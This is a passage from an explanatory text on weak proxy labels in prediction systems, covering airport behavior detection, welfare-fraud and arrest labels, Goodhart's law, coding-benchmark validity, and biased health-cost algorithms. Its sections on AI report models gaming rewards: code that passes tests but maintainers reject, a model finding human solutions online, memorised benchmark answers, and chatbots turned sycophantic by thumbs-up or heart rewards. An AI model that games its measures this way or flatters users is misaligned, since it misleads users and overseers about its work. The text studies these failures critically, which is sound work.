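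The department also compared the officers' choices with random selection, and the officers found more high-risk passengers. But they knew which passengers had been chosen at random, so they could have searched the others more carefully. Some airports also left certain types of passengers out of the random group.

A small 2010 study of a similar program in another country had a better control. Passengers selected for their behavior were more likely to face further questioning than passengers selected at random, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared the first group with people who had similar physical attributes. The researchers concluded that the original result came more from profiling than from observing behavior. The airport company could run the same check on its cameras.

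People are also poor at detecting lies under easier conditions. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) combined results from 24,483 people who had tried to distinguish lies from truths without training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and they recognized only 47% of the lies. They were better at detecting lies when they could hear the speaker than when they could only see them. Speakers who badly wanted to be believed looked more deceptive, so an honest traveler who is afraid of missing a flight may look more deceptive too.

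### The department's defense

DHS rejected GAO's advice to limit the program's funding until there was better evidence. It argued that most research on lying studies trivial lies told in laboratories, whereas someone on a suicide mission has everything at stake. It also said that officers listened to passengers as well as watching them, and that some supporting research was unpublished for security reasons.

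The department's best argument was that the program looked for people who were unusually stressed or afraid and sent them for more screening, but didn't try to identify liars or terrorists. The department cited a 2008 National Research Council report, which found that the evidence linking behavior to mental states was strongest for simple emotions and weak for deception.

Stress is easier to detect than intent, and a search does less harm than an arrest, but the argument still needs evidence that people who plan attacks look more stressed than the many travelers who are late, ill or scared of flying. GAO replied that the TSA's own plans described the goal as finding people who intend to do harm. It added that the conversations took place after officers had chosen whom to refer, and that the research it had reviewed included high-stakes cases such as police interviews with a murder suspect.

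The TSA later cut its list of signs from 94 to 36 and gave GAO 178 sources to support them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) reports that 175 of these provided no valid evidence for the signs they were meant to support. Most were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations or screenshots of medical websites. That left 28 of the 36 signs without valid evidence. Some of these signs may still work, but after ten years of using behavior detection, the TSA could not show that they did. GAO reports that in fiscal year 2017 the TSA ended the separate program and began moving its officers to ordinary screening.

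### Inaccurate claims in place of fraud

The British welfare model described earlier learned to find "fraud" from claims that contained inaccuracies. Like a count of airport arrests, this label records what happened, although investigators wanted to know what someone intended. According to Coston, independent investigations found that the system made more errors for some groups than others, with differences by age and disability.

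Such a label can apply more often to one group than another even when cheating is equally common in both. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 claimants, 20 of whom cheat. In the first group, people's circumstances rarely change, and 30 people make honest mistakes. In the second, many people have an illness that comes and goes, so they have to report changes more often, and 130 make honest mistakes. The label "inaccurate" then applies to 5% of the first group and 15% of the second, so a model that predicts the label perfectly will flag three times as many people in the second group.

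The label would be fine if the department only wanted to correct its payments. It becomes a problem when an investigator treats a flagged claim as a sign of dishonesty.

### One million travelers

Suppose the airport company somehow solves the labeling problem, and its system flags 88% of people with hostile intent and clears 88% of everyone else. Suppose also that one million people walk through the terminal and 100 of them intend harm.

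The system flags 88 of those 100 and misses the other 12. It also flags 12% of the other 999,900, which is 119,988 people. Officers therefore have 120,076 people to search, of whom about 1 in 1,360 is hostile. Being flagged multiplies the odds of hostile intent by 88% ÷ 12%, or about 7.3, but those odds started at only about 1 in 10,000.

Even this example favors the system, because it assumes that too many people intend harm. An estimated 1.3 billion people passed through checkpoints at the TSA program's airports in two years. At a rate of 100 in every million, 130,000 of them would have intended harm.

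Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a system that flagged nobody would classify 99.99% of travelers correctly, compared with 88% for this one. For half of the flagged people to be hostile, the system could wrongly flag only 88 of the 999,900 harmless travelers, or about 1 in 11,400. *The Liar's Walk* had only 162 participants, but the company would have to test about 34,000 harmless people without flagging any of them to be 95% confident that false alarms were that rare.

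A false alarm leads only to a search, and under these assumptions officers would find about seven times as many attackers by searching the people the system flags as by searching the same number of people at random. But a TSA referral took 13 minutes on average, so searching everyone flagged would take about 26,000 hours. Officers might also stop searching carefully after hundreds of false alarms in a row.

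### Pseudoscience or a weak cue?

Mel Andrews, Andrew Smart and Abeba Birhane argued in 2024 that machine learning is reviving pseudoscience, in particular physiognomy, the old practice of judging character from appearance. The charge doesn't fit all research on gait. Unlike the shape of a person's skull, the way they walk may well change when they have something to hide, and *The Liar's Walk* provides some evidence that it does. The charge fits much better when a company takes results from people hiding something in a staged experiment and makes claims about who is dangerous, without evidence connecting the two.

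The usual reply is that a weak cue can still be useful in combination with others. Suppose the company adds more cues, each with the same 88% accuracy in both directions, and the system flags only people who test positive on all of them. If the errors are unrelated, the results improve quickly:

| Number of cues | People flagged | Hostile people among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120,076 | 88 | 1 in 1,360 |
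| 2 | 14,476 | 77 | 1 in 187 |
| 3 | 1,796 | 68 | 1 in 26 |

But errors in reading behavior are probably related. A traveler who is terrified of flying may have a tense walk, face and voice, so checking the face and voice as well as the walk would repeat much of the same error. A different kind of cue, such as a forged passport, would add more information than another behavioral one.

Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, combined 144 sets of liars and truth tellers to test how well several cues together reveal a lie. They estimated that the formulas from these studies would be right about 68% of the time on new cases, compared with 54% for people. The combined cues correlated 0.52 with lying, and the best single cue correlated 0.43, so most of the information came from one cue. They found that strongly motivated lies were no easier to detect than others, which counts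 against the department's argument about high stakes.

This supports combining cues, but it offers little support for cameras that watch people walk, because about half of the cues came from what people said and only a fifth were visible. If the airport system correctly classified 68% of hostile travelers and 68% of everyone else, it would flag about 320,000 of the million travelers, including 68 of the 100 hostile ones.

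The 68% figure is also a calculation, and tests on new cases can turn out worse. UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* describes how the psychologist Leanne ten Brinke and her colleagues used a combination of signs, such as a raised eyebrow, a smile and tentative words, to tell honest public appeals from deceptive ones with 90% accuracy. When she tested the earlier findings on new cases, they didn't hold up. *Lessons From Pinocchio* gives a likely reason for such failures. Its simulations suggest that small studies and journals' preference for positive results may have greatly exaggerated how strongly many cues are linked to lying.

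## When people or models are rewarded for the label

If airports searched everyone who walked nervously, smugglers would have a reason to practice walking calmly. Any link researchers had found between gait and intent would then weaken, even if they had measured it correctly. The same can happen to any label once somebody gains from it. Past data show how the label and the trait went together when people had less reason to aim for the label. A reward encourages people to get the label in the easiest way, which may have nothing to do with the trait. Job applicants who rehearse test questions or give a take-home test to an AI are doing this. A model can do it too, because training makes it more likely to produce whatever scores well.

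The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a pattern in past statistics tends to break down once somebody uses it to control what people do. Goodhart's law is now better known as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Donald Campbell, who had earlier developed the table of traits and methods with Fiske, similarly warned that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it.

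The short form is too strong, because some rewarded labels lose only a little of their value. How much they lose depends on what goes wrong.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. The examples below come from *New paper* (2018), a summary by MIRI, the AI research institute where Garrabrant worked. Each example uses the fact that tall people tend to be better at basketball.

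| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores on the label partly reflect things other than the trait | A random 7-foot person would probably play worse than the best player, who is 6 feet 3 inches |
| Extremal | The usual relationship breaks down at extreme values | The tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | Someone raises the label in a way that doesn't affect the trait | A person who wants to be taller takes up basketball |
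| Adversarial | Other people exploit the label for their own ends | Aspiring professionals lie about their height |

In the causal example, skill is the proxy and height is the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example that matters more for AI, in which long answers tend to be better because informative answers take more words. If developers reward a model for answers that resemble the good ones, it may learn to write longer answers that contain no more information.

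The best-known adversarial example is a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which British officials offered a reward for dead cobras and some people began breeding cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the mechanisms often occur together. Only the regressional mechanism is unavoidable, because it affects every label that doesn't match the trait exactly.

### What selection does without any gaming

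Suppose a test score and ability correlate 0.5 and both follow a bell-shaped curve. If we measure each in standard deviations from its average, then

average ability at a given score = correlation × score

Applicants who score 3 standard deviations above the mean will therefore average only 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in ability. The part of ability that the score doesn't predict averages zero at every score, including the highest.

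The average gap between score and ability grows as the company becomes more selective, from half a standard deviation for people who score 1 to one and a half for people who score 3. Ability also varies a lot among people with the same score, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²), or 0.87. About 4% of applicants who score 3 are below average in ability, and another 4% have an ability of 3 or more.

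Nobody has cheated here, and the company still benefits from the test. The average top scorer is more able than 93% of all applicants. The company will be disappointed only if it expected top scorers' ability to be as exceptional as their scores.

Selecting for high labels can do harm if a few labels have very large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a simple model in which the label equals the goal plus an error. With bell-shaped errors, the model produces only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. But if extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme values of the goal, the correlation between label and goal becomes negative among the highest labels.

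A few cheats can have a similar effect. Suppose 100,000 people take the test, and 1,000 of them, who are of average ability, buy the answers and score 4. About 134 of the honest applicants score above 3, with an average ability of about 1.6. But the cheats outnumber them, so the average ability of everyone who scores above 3 is only about 0.2. Applicants who score between 2 and 3 average about 1.2, so the company would do better to hire from that group than from its top scorers. Yet the correlation between score and ability across all 100,000 people falls only from 0.50 to 0.46. A company that monitors only this correlation could easily miss the problem, so it should also check the top scorers separately.

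### Code that passes the tests

Developers often train AI coding models by rewarding them when their code passes automated tests, and they compare finished models on benchmarks that use similar tests. SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used, came out in August 2024 and has 500 tasks from 12 open-source projects. The model gets the project's code and a description of a problem, and it writes a change. Software then runs tests that the model hasn't seen.

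In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported how often project maintainers would accept changes that pass the benchmark's tests. Maintainers decide which changes to merge into a project's official code. METR recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in the benchmark. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models from 2024 and 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and decided whether to accept each change or ask for more work.

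Roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after METR allowed for noise in the maintainers' decisions. To measure that noise, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers didn't know which changes were which, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones. They thought those changes were on average about 90% of the way to ready, so many of the rejections were probably over details on which maintainers differ.

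METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68% to account for rejections that human work also receives. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted acceptance rate would be 50%. The models' test scores were still 24 percentage points higher on average than their adjusted acceptance rates, compared with 35 points before the adjustment.

The adjustment assumes that the maintainers' pickiness affects human and AI changes in the same proportion. It also relies on only 47 human changes, so their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. The adjusted score of 50% could then be anywhere from 43% to 63%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

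Maintainers rejected some changes over style or the project's standards. Other changes broke something else or didn't fix the problem, so the tests had missed real faults. In one calculation, METR estimated how long a person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the test results and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions.

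METR is careful about what the study doesn't show:

- It doesn't show that AI models are incapable of writing code that maintainers would accept. Better instructions might fix many of the problems.
- It doesn't compare AI with people under equal conditions. The models had one attempt, while human developers usually get feedback and revise their work.
- It doesn't show that benchmarks are useless, or that people shouldn't use them to compare models.

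The study also can't show that rewarding models for passing tests made the tests less valid, because the tests may never have covered everything maintainers care about. Goodhart's law predicts that the gap between test scores and merge scores will grow as developers train harder on tests, but METR has only weak evidence of that. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than merge scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is too uncertain to show that the gap is growing.

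In a smaller study from August 2025, a model did get the label without doing the work. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two open-source projects, and in several runs the model found the human solution online. METR excluded those runs. In the rest, the model passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 changes that METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge. The four that had passed the tests needed about 26 more minutes of human work on average.

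### Newer benchmarks

All of these models are now more than a year old, and the benchmark has fallen out of favor. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had often failed. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests accepted only code that used a specific function name that the task description never mentioned. Others checked for fixes that nobody had asked for.

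Those flaws affect about 82 of the 500 tasks, so even an excellent model would struggle to score much above 84% on merit. But some of the answers were also in the models' training data. The code is public, and every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some original fixes or task descriptions from memory. One of OpenAI's models solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Flawed tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so nobody can tell from a score of 80% how good a model is.

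OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation later in 2026, after its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If that estimate is right, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests so incomplete that an unfinished fix could pass.

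In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tried instead to measure whether a maintainer would merge the change. For the second version, introduced that October in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. They wrote criteria for correctness and design, including some that the instructions don't state. For example, a model that fixes a bug in one place should notice the same bug in similar code. A change that fails any "blocking" criterion gets zero, and other changes get a weighted score.

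| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

A change can receive a partial score, so none of these figures is the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. They also can't be compared directly with METR's results, which come from much smaller tasks.

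Every model in the table scored lower on the second version, as we would expect from harder tasks. More interestingly, SWE-2 fell from third to sixth among the eight models that Cognition compared. Its developers may have tuned it to tasks like the older ones, or it may handle large changes less well. FrontierCode is probably a better label than a set of automated tests, but developers now have a reason to aim for high scores on it too.

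### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. After a model has learned from example answers, OpenAI has it respond to many prompts and scores the responses with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

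A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, combined with other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

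Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. But none of the evaluations that could block a release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the evaluation and trial results were favorable.

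The trial was a weak check because its measures of success included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which had also been part of the reward. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, training on clicks will produce a more flattering model, and the same clicks will make that model look like an improvement. Only the expert testers judged the model independently of the clicks.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over problems with a model's behavior, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and user trials looked good. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said the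 company would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

These accounts come from OpenAI, which called its explanation an early assessment. The update combined several changes, including some to ChatGPT's memory feature, and OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs data.

### Later evidence on user approval

Researchers at Meta ran such an experiment, using hearts instead of thumbs. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which chatbot messages would get a heart, or "Love" reaction. Only about one message in 1,000 gets one. The label looked good at first. New users who gave more hearts were somewhat more likely to still be using the chatbot a week later. Across ten versions of the chatbot not trained to win hearts, the model's predictions correlated 0.95 with changes in the actual rate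 of hearts.

They then trained three versions that differed only in the weight the reward gave to predicted hearts. In a live test, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% compared with no weight, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%, so the predictions still worked for hearts. But scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. The chatbot's tone became "more positive and bubbly".

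With too much of this training, the model began repeating endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" It had learned to say goodbye because people often give a heart as they end a conversation. This is a clear case of the causal mechanism. Han and colleagues say in their introduction that training maintained helpfulness and safety, but their detailed results show some decline in both. They recommend using the predictions only alongside separate checks.

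Studies of flattering chatbots suggest that people's approval is a poor guide to what is good for them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. In another part of the research, people who used a sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people who used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

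*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that people were less satisfied with a deliberately objective assistant than with an ordinary one (3.76 vs. 4.41 out of 5) and trusted it less. But they didn't rate sycophantic assistants significantly differently from the ordinary one. A company that trains on such ratings might therefore lose honest disagreement without gaining much approval from extra flattery.

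*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked at real conversations with Claude that might leave users with less control over their own beliefs or decisions. Among rated conversations, these got a thumbs-up more often than average. This doesn't show that the troubling parts caused the higher ratings, because the ratings cover whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

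### Signs that a rewarded label is drifting

The clearest warning sign is that scores on the label keep rising while a second measure, which nobody is rewarded for, stays flat or falls. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes an example from Meta, where a team developed 15 versions of a chatbot to make it more engaging. The team trained a reward model to predict which of two replies people would prefer, then measured how often the model scored a new version's reply higher than the old version's. A rate of 50% means no difference.

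For version 12, this figure was 70.7% on prompts from users, the kind the team had used to train the reward model, but 43.7% on prompts from inside the company. In a live test, the number of people using the chatbot barely changed, and the amount each person used it fell by 2.9%. The previous version had raised the number of users by 4.5% and use per person by 18.2%. The team now treats a large gap between the two kinds of prompts as a warning and tries to keep the preference figure below 65%. Engagement grew again in later versions, though there were only three of them. Engagement is also a proxy, and the team couldn't have used it to detect that people were using the chatbot too much.

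Someone has to keep the second measure going, which is easier with a fixed routine. Suppose a company rewards its coding model for passing tests and wants to know whether maintainers would accept the code:

1. Before the reward begins, have maintainers review a sample of changes, so that there is a starting point for comparison.
2. Every quarter, have them review a new random sample, plus some extra changes with the highest test scores.
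3. Hide the test results, and mix in old changes from before the reward. If maintainers become stricter, they will accept fewer of the old changes too.
4. Keep their decisions out of the model's training and out of anyone's bonus.
5. Decide in advance how large a gap will lead to an investigation, and then read the changes that passed the tests but that maintainers rejected.

After a few quarters, the results might look like this:

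| Quarter | Pass the tests | New changes accepted | Old changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reward | 50% | 40% | 70% |
| First | 62% | 46% | 69% |
| Second | 74% | 47% | 71% |
| Third | 83% | 45% | 70% |

The code probably improved in the first quarter. After that, the model got better at passing tests, but maintainers accepted no more of its work than before. They still judged the old changes the same way, so stricter standards don't explain the result.

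A flat line is informative only if the sample is large enough. With 200 new changes each quarter, the difference between two quarters has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so a single flat quarter could hide a real improvement. Here, though, acceptance would have reached about 62% by the third quarter if it had kept pace with the tests since the first, and the 17-point shortfall is too large to be due to chance. A second measure that rises more slowly than the label is less worrying, because a label usually overstates improvement even when no one is gaming it.

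The fourth step is the hardest to follow. If the company holds back a model because maintainers rejected too much of its code, the developers will try again until a version passes, and the maintainers' decisions will become a target too. The company can reduce this risk by periodically bringing in new tasks and reviewers, and by setting aside part of each sample for maintainers to review only at the end of the year. OpenAI's sycophancy tests carry the same risk now that they can block a release.

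## Replacing, correcting or giving up a weak label

A team that finds a weakness in its label can replace the label, correct for its errors, make weaker claims, or drop the project. The best-documented repair concerns the American health programs described at the start, which chose patients by predicting the cost of their care.

### The health-cost label

These programs give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used algorithm that selects such patients. The study used records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th for enrollment.

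The algorithm predicted costs well for both Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 a year and white patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia.

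Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but people may still struggle to reach a clinic or get time off work, and some distrust doctors. Because the score predicted cost, a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. The developers had left race out of the inputs, but that couldn't solve the problem because the error was in the label. Predicting cost more accurately wouldn't solve it either. For example, adding each patient's distance from the nearest specialist might improve predictions of cost but worsen predictions of need.

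The researchers then trained three new models that differed only in their label. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores.

| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
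| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but a team that compared only the three models' accuracy might have missed this effect. The models' predictions were highly correlated, and each model predicted the other models' labels reasonably well.

In this study, the researchers estimated that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients who qualify automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. Their simulation replaced white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. It used patients' actual health that year, which a real model would have to predict. With the model trained on chronic conditions, the share was only 26.7%.

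The study also reports an 84% reduction in bias, based on the manufacturer's data on 3.7 million insured patients. In those data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers switched to a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell to 7,758. Neither figure shows whether anyone's health improved.

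Doctors made the final decision for many patients, but they did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the most predicted conditions at each score would have raised it to 26.9%.

Replacing a label works if another record is closer to the quantity of interest and doesn't have the same errors. The number of chronic conditions is closer to need than cost is, but a condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people who rarely see a doctor may still look healthier than they are. The program is also meant to help the patients who would benefit most, and Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume these are the patients with the greatest needs.

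### Combining several labels

When every available label is flawed, a team can combine several of them. *Achieving Fair Inference Using Error-Prone Outcomes* (Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues, 2021) uses a measurement model, which treats health as a hidden quantity that affects several recorded labels. The main assumption is that the labels' errors are unrelated, so the labels are correlated only because health affects them all.

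With at least three labels, this assumption lets us estimate how closely each one follows the hidden trait. If cost correlates *a* with health and the number of conditions correlates *b*, then cost and conditions should correlate *a* × *b* with each other. The same goes for every other pair, so for cost, conditions and blood pressure we get

a² = (cost–conditions correlation × cost–blood pressure correlation) ÷ conditions–blood pressure correlation

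Suppose these three correlations are 0.42, 0.35 and 0.30. Then a² = 0.42 × 0.35 ÷ 0.30 = 0.49, so cost correlates 0.7 with health. We can calculate this without observing health directly, but not from a single label.

Combining labels also averages out some of their errors. If four labels each correlate 0.5 with a trait and have unrelated errors, their average correlates 0.76 with it. But if the errors correlate 0.5 with each other, the correlation is only 0.59.

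Boeschoten and colleagues used eight labels, including costs, blood pressure and the number of chronic conditions. Their data were the artificial patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues had published in place of the confidential ones. They compared three scores by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than white patients with the same score:

| Score | Extra conditions among Black patients |
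|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.96 |
| Predicted cost, adjusted for race | 0.58 |
| Predicted hidden health, adjusted for race | 0.05 |

The last gap is small enough to be due to chance. The model also estimated that white patients cost 21.9% more than equally healthy Black patients.

The result is promising, but the check wasn't independent, because the number of chronic conditions was one of the eight labels. The assumption about errors is also doubtful, since total cost includes avoidable cost. More generally, a measurement model estimates whatever its labels have in common. If all of them are more complete for people who see doctors often, the hidden quantity will partly be access to doctors.

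### Measuring a random sample

A team can also collect a better measure for a few people and use it to correct the label for everyone. The music service described earlier considerably improved its predictions using only 400 listeners' ratings of random songs.

Suppose nurses assess 400 Black and 400 white patients, chosen at random, and score their needs from 0 to 100. Their scores average 9 points higher than the label for Black patients and 2 points higher for white patients, so the label understates Black patients' needs by 7 points relative to white patients'. If the gap between the nurse's score and the label has a standard deviation of 10 points across patients, the margin of error on that 7-point difference is about 1.4 points. The team could add 9 points to the label for Black patients and 2 for white patients, or train a second model to predict the gap.

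The patients have to be chosen at random, because referrals would leave out those whose illness their doctors overlook. The nurses' judgment also has to be better than the label. For some traits, such as the intent to attack an airport, nobody has a better measure.

### Arrest as a label for offending

Courts can't observe every crime, so developers of risk scores use arrests as the label. Many researchers have considered arrests for violent crimes a fairly unbiased record. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this on about 3.5 million violent incidents known to the police in 16 US states.

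Within the same state, the police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested white offenders at higher rates, largely because arrest rates were lower in areas where more of the offenders were Black. In those areas, the police may put less effort into less serious crimes with Black victims, or residents may be less willing to cooperate with the police.

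For drug crimes, the error seems to go the other way. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, though Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. A single adjustment for race therefore can't repair the label. Police records can't reveal the full error either, because they leave out unreported crimes.

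When a team can't measure the error, it can still work out how much its conclusions depend on it. This is called a sensitivity analysis. Suppose a model assesses 1,000 defendants:

| | Flagged as high-risk | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 200 | 200 |
| Not arrested again | 120 | 480 |

According to the arrest data, the model wrongly flagged 120 of 600 harmless people, or 20%. Now suppose that 100 of those 600 committed a crime without being caught. If the model flagged all 100, it wrongly flagged only 20 of the 500 people who were really harmless, or 4%. If it flagged none of them, it wrongly flagged 120 of 500, or 24%. The share of offenders it missed could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, compared with the 50% calculated from arrests. The team should report these ranges along with the number of hidden offenders it assumed.

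Fogliato and colleagues applied this method to COMPAS. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones and missed white reoffenders more often than Black ones. A popular explanation was that these gaps merely reflected a higher rearrest rate among Black defendants. The researchers supposed instead that white defendants had actually reoffended at the same rate as Black defendants, which would mean that 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being caught. In most of the possible cases, the gaps would be even larger than ProPublica reported.

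The calculation assumes that there were no false arrests and that the police caught every Black reoffender. The researchers call these assumptions implausible and say they made them to simplify the explanation. The result shows that equal rates of offending wouldn't necessarily make the gaps disappear, but it doesn't show that 12% is the right figure.

### Claiming less, or stopping

The simplest remedy is to claim only what the label records. A hospital can use predicted costs to plan its budget, and a court can call its score "risk of rearrest". But this helps only if the decision still makes sense given what the label records. A judge who jails someone because of a high risk of rearrest may partly be jailing them for living where the police make many arrests.

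A team should stop if no useful claim remains, if the input carries no information about the trait, or if the law forbids the use, as the EU does with emotion recognition at work. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, break validity down into questions about whether the task is legitimate and the data are suitable. It is better to answer such questions before building anything, because giving up is much harder once a product exists.

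If a company drops its model, though, somebody still has to choose whom to hire or treat. A model trained on a weak label may be better than whatever replaces it.

### What a weak predictor is worth

Sackett and colleagues estimated that work samples have a correlation of 0.33 with job performance. As with test scores and ability, multiplying the correlation by the average score of the people hired gives their average performance. On a bell-shaped curve, the top tenth of applicants have an average score 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. If a company hires them, their average performance will be 0.33 × 1.755 = 0.58 standard deviations above that of all applicants, which is the average the company would expect if it hired by lottery. Someone at that higher level would perform better than about 72% of applicants.

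About 23% of the people hired would be in the top tenth of performers, compared with 10% if hiring were by lottery. But about 27% would be worse than the average applicant.

An unstructured interview, with a correlation of 0.19, would raise average performance by only 0.33 standard deviations, so a company that replaced its test with one would lose more than 40% of the benefit. The benefit is also smaller when a company is less selective. If it used the test to hire half of its applicants, the average performance of those hired would be only 0.26 standard deviations above the mean.

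### Judges and bail

The strongest evidence that a model can beat human judgment comes from bail decisions. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model on New York City cases to predict which defendants would miss a court date if a judge released them before trial. New York law told judges to consider only this risk, so the label was close to the quantity of interest. (The study uses the word "crime" for missed court dates in New York, which can make its results sound different from what they are.)

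In a simulation, following the model's ranking could either reduce missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people or reduce jailing by 41.9% without increasing missed court dates.

People in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody knows whether they would have missed one if released. For the main simulation, the researchers assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like similar defendants whom judges had released. This assumption could be wrong if judges noticed something that wasn't in the data, such as a gang tattoo.

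The working paper by Kleinberg and colleagues describes two ways of checking this. One relies on the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. The researchers took the people whom the most lenient judges had released and used the model to select the riskiest of them for jail until the release rate matched that of the next fifth. Because all of these people had been released, the researchers knew how they had behaved. The model's choices reduced missed court dates by 20.1%, compared with 9.9% for the stricter judges' choices.

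The other check assumed the worst case, that everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court. Even then, the main simulation would cut missed court dates by about 14% (58.3% of its original reduction) or the number of people in jail by about 19% (44.2% of its original reduction).

The judges' own decisions were also a useful label. The researchers trained another model to predict whom judges would release, and its choices led to better results than the judges' did, probably because judges are inconsistent and a model that imitates them leaves out the effects of a bad mood or a defendant's clothes. The model would still copy any bias that most judges share.

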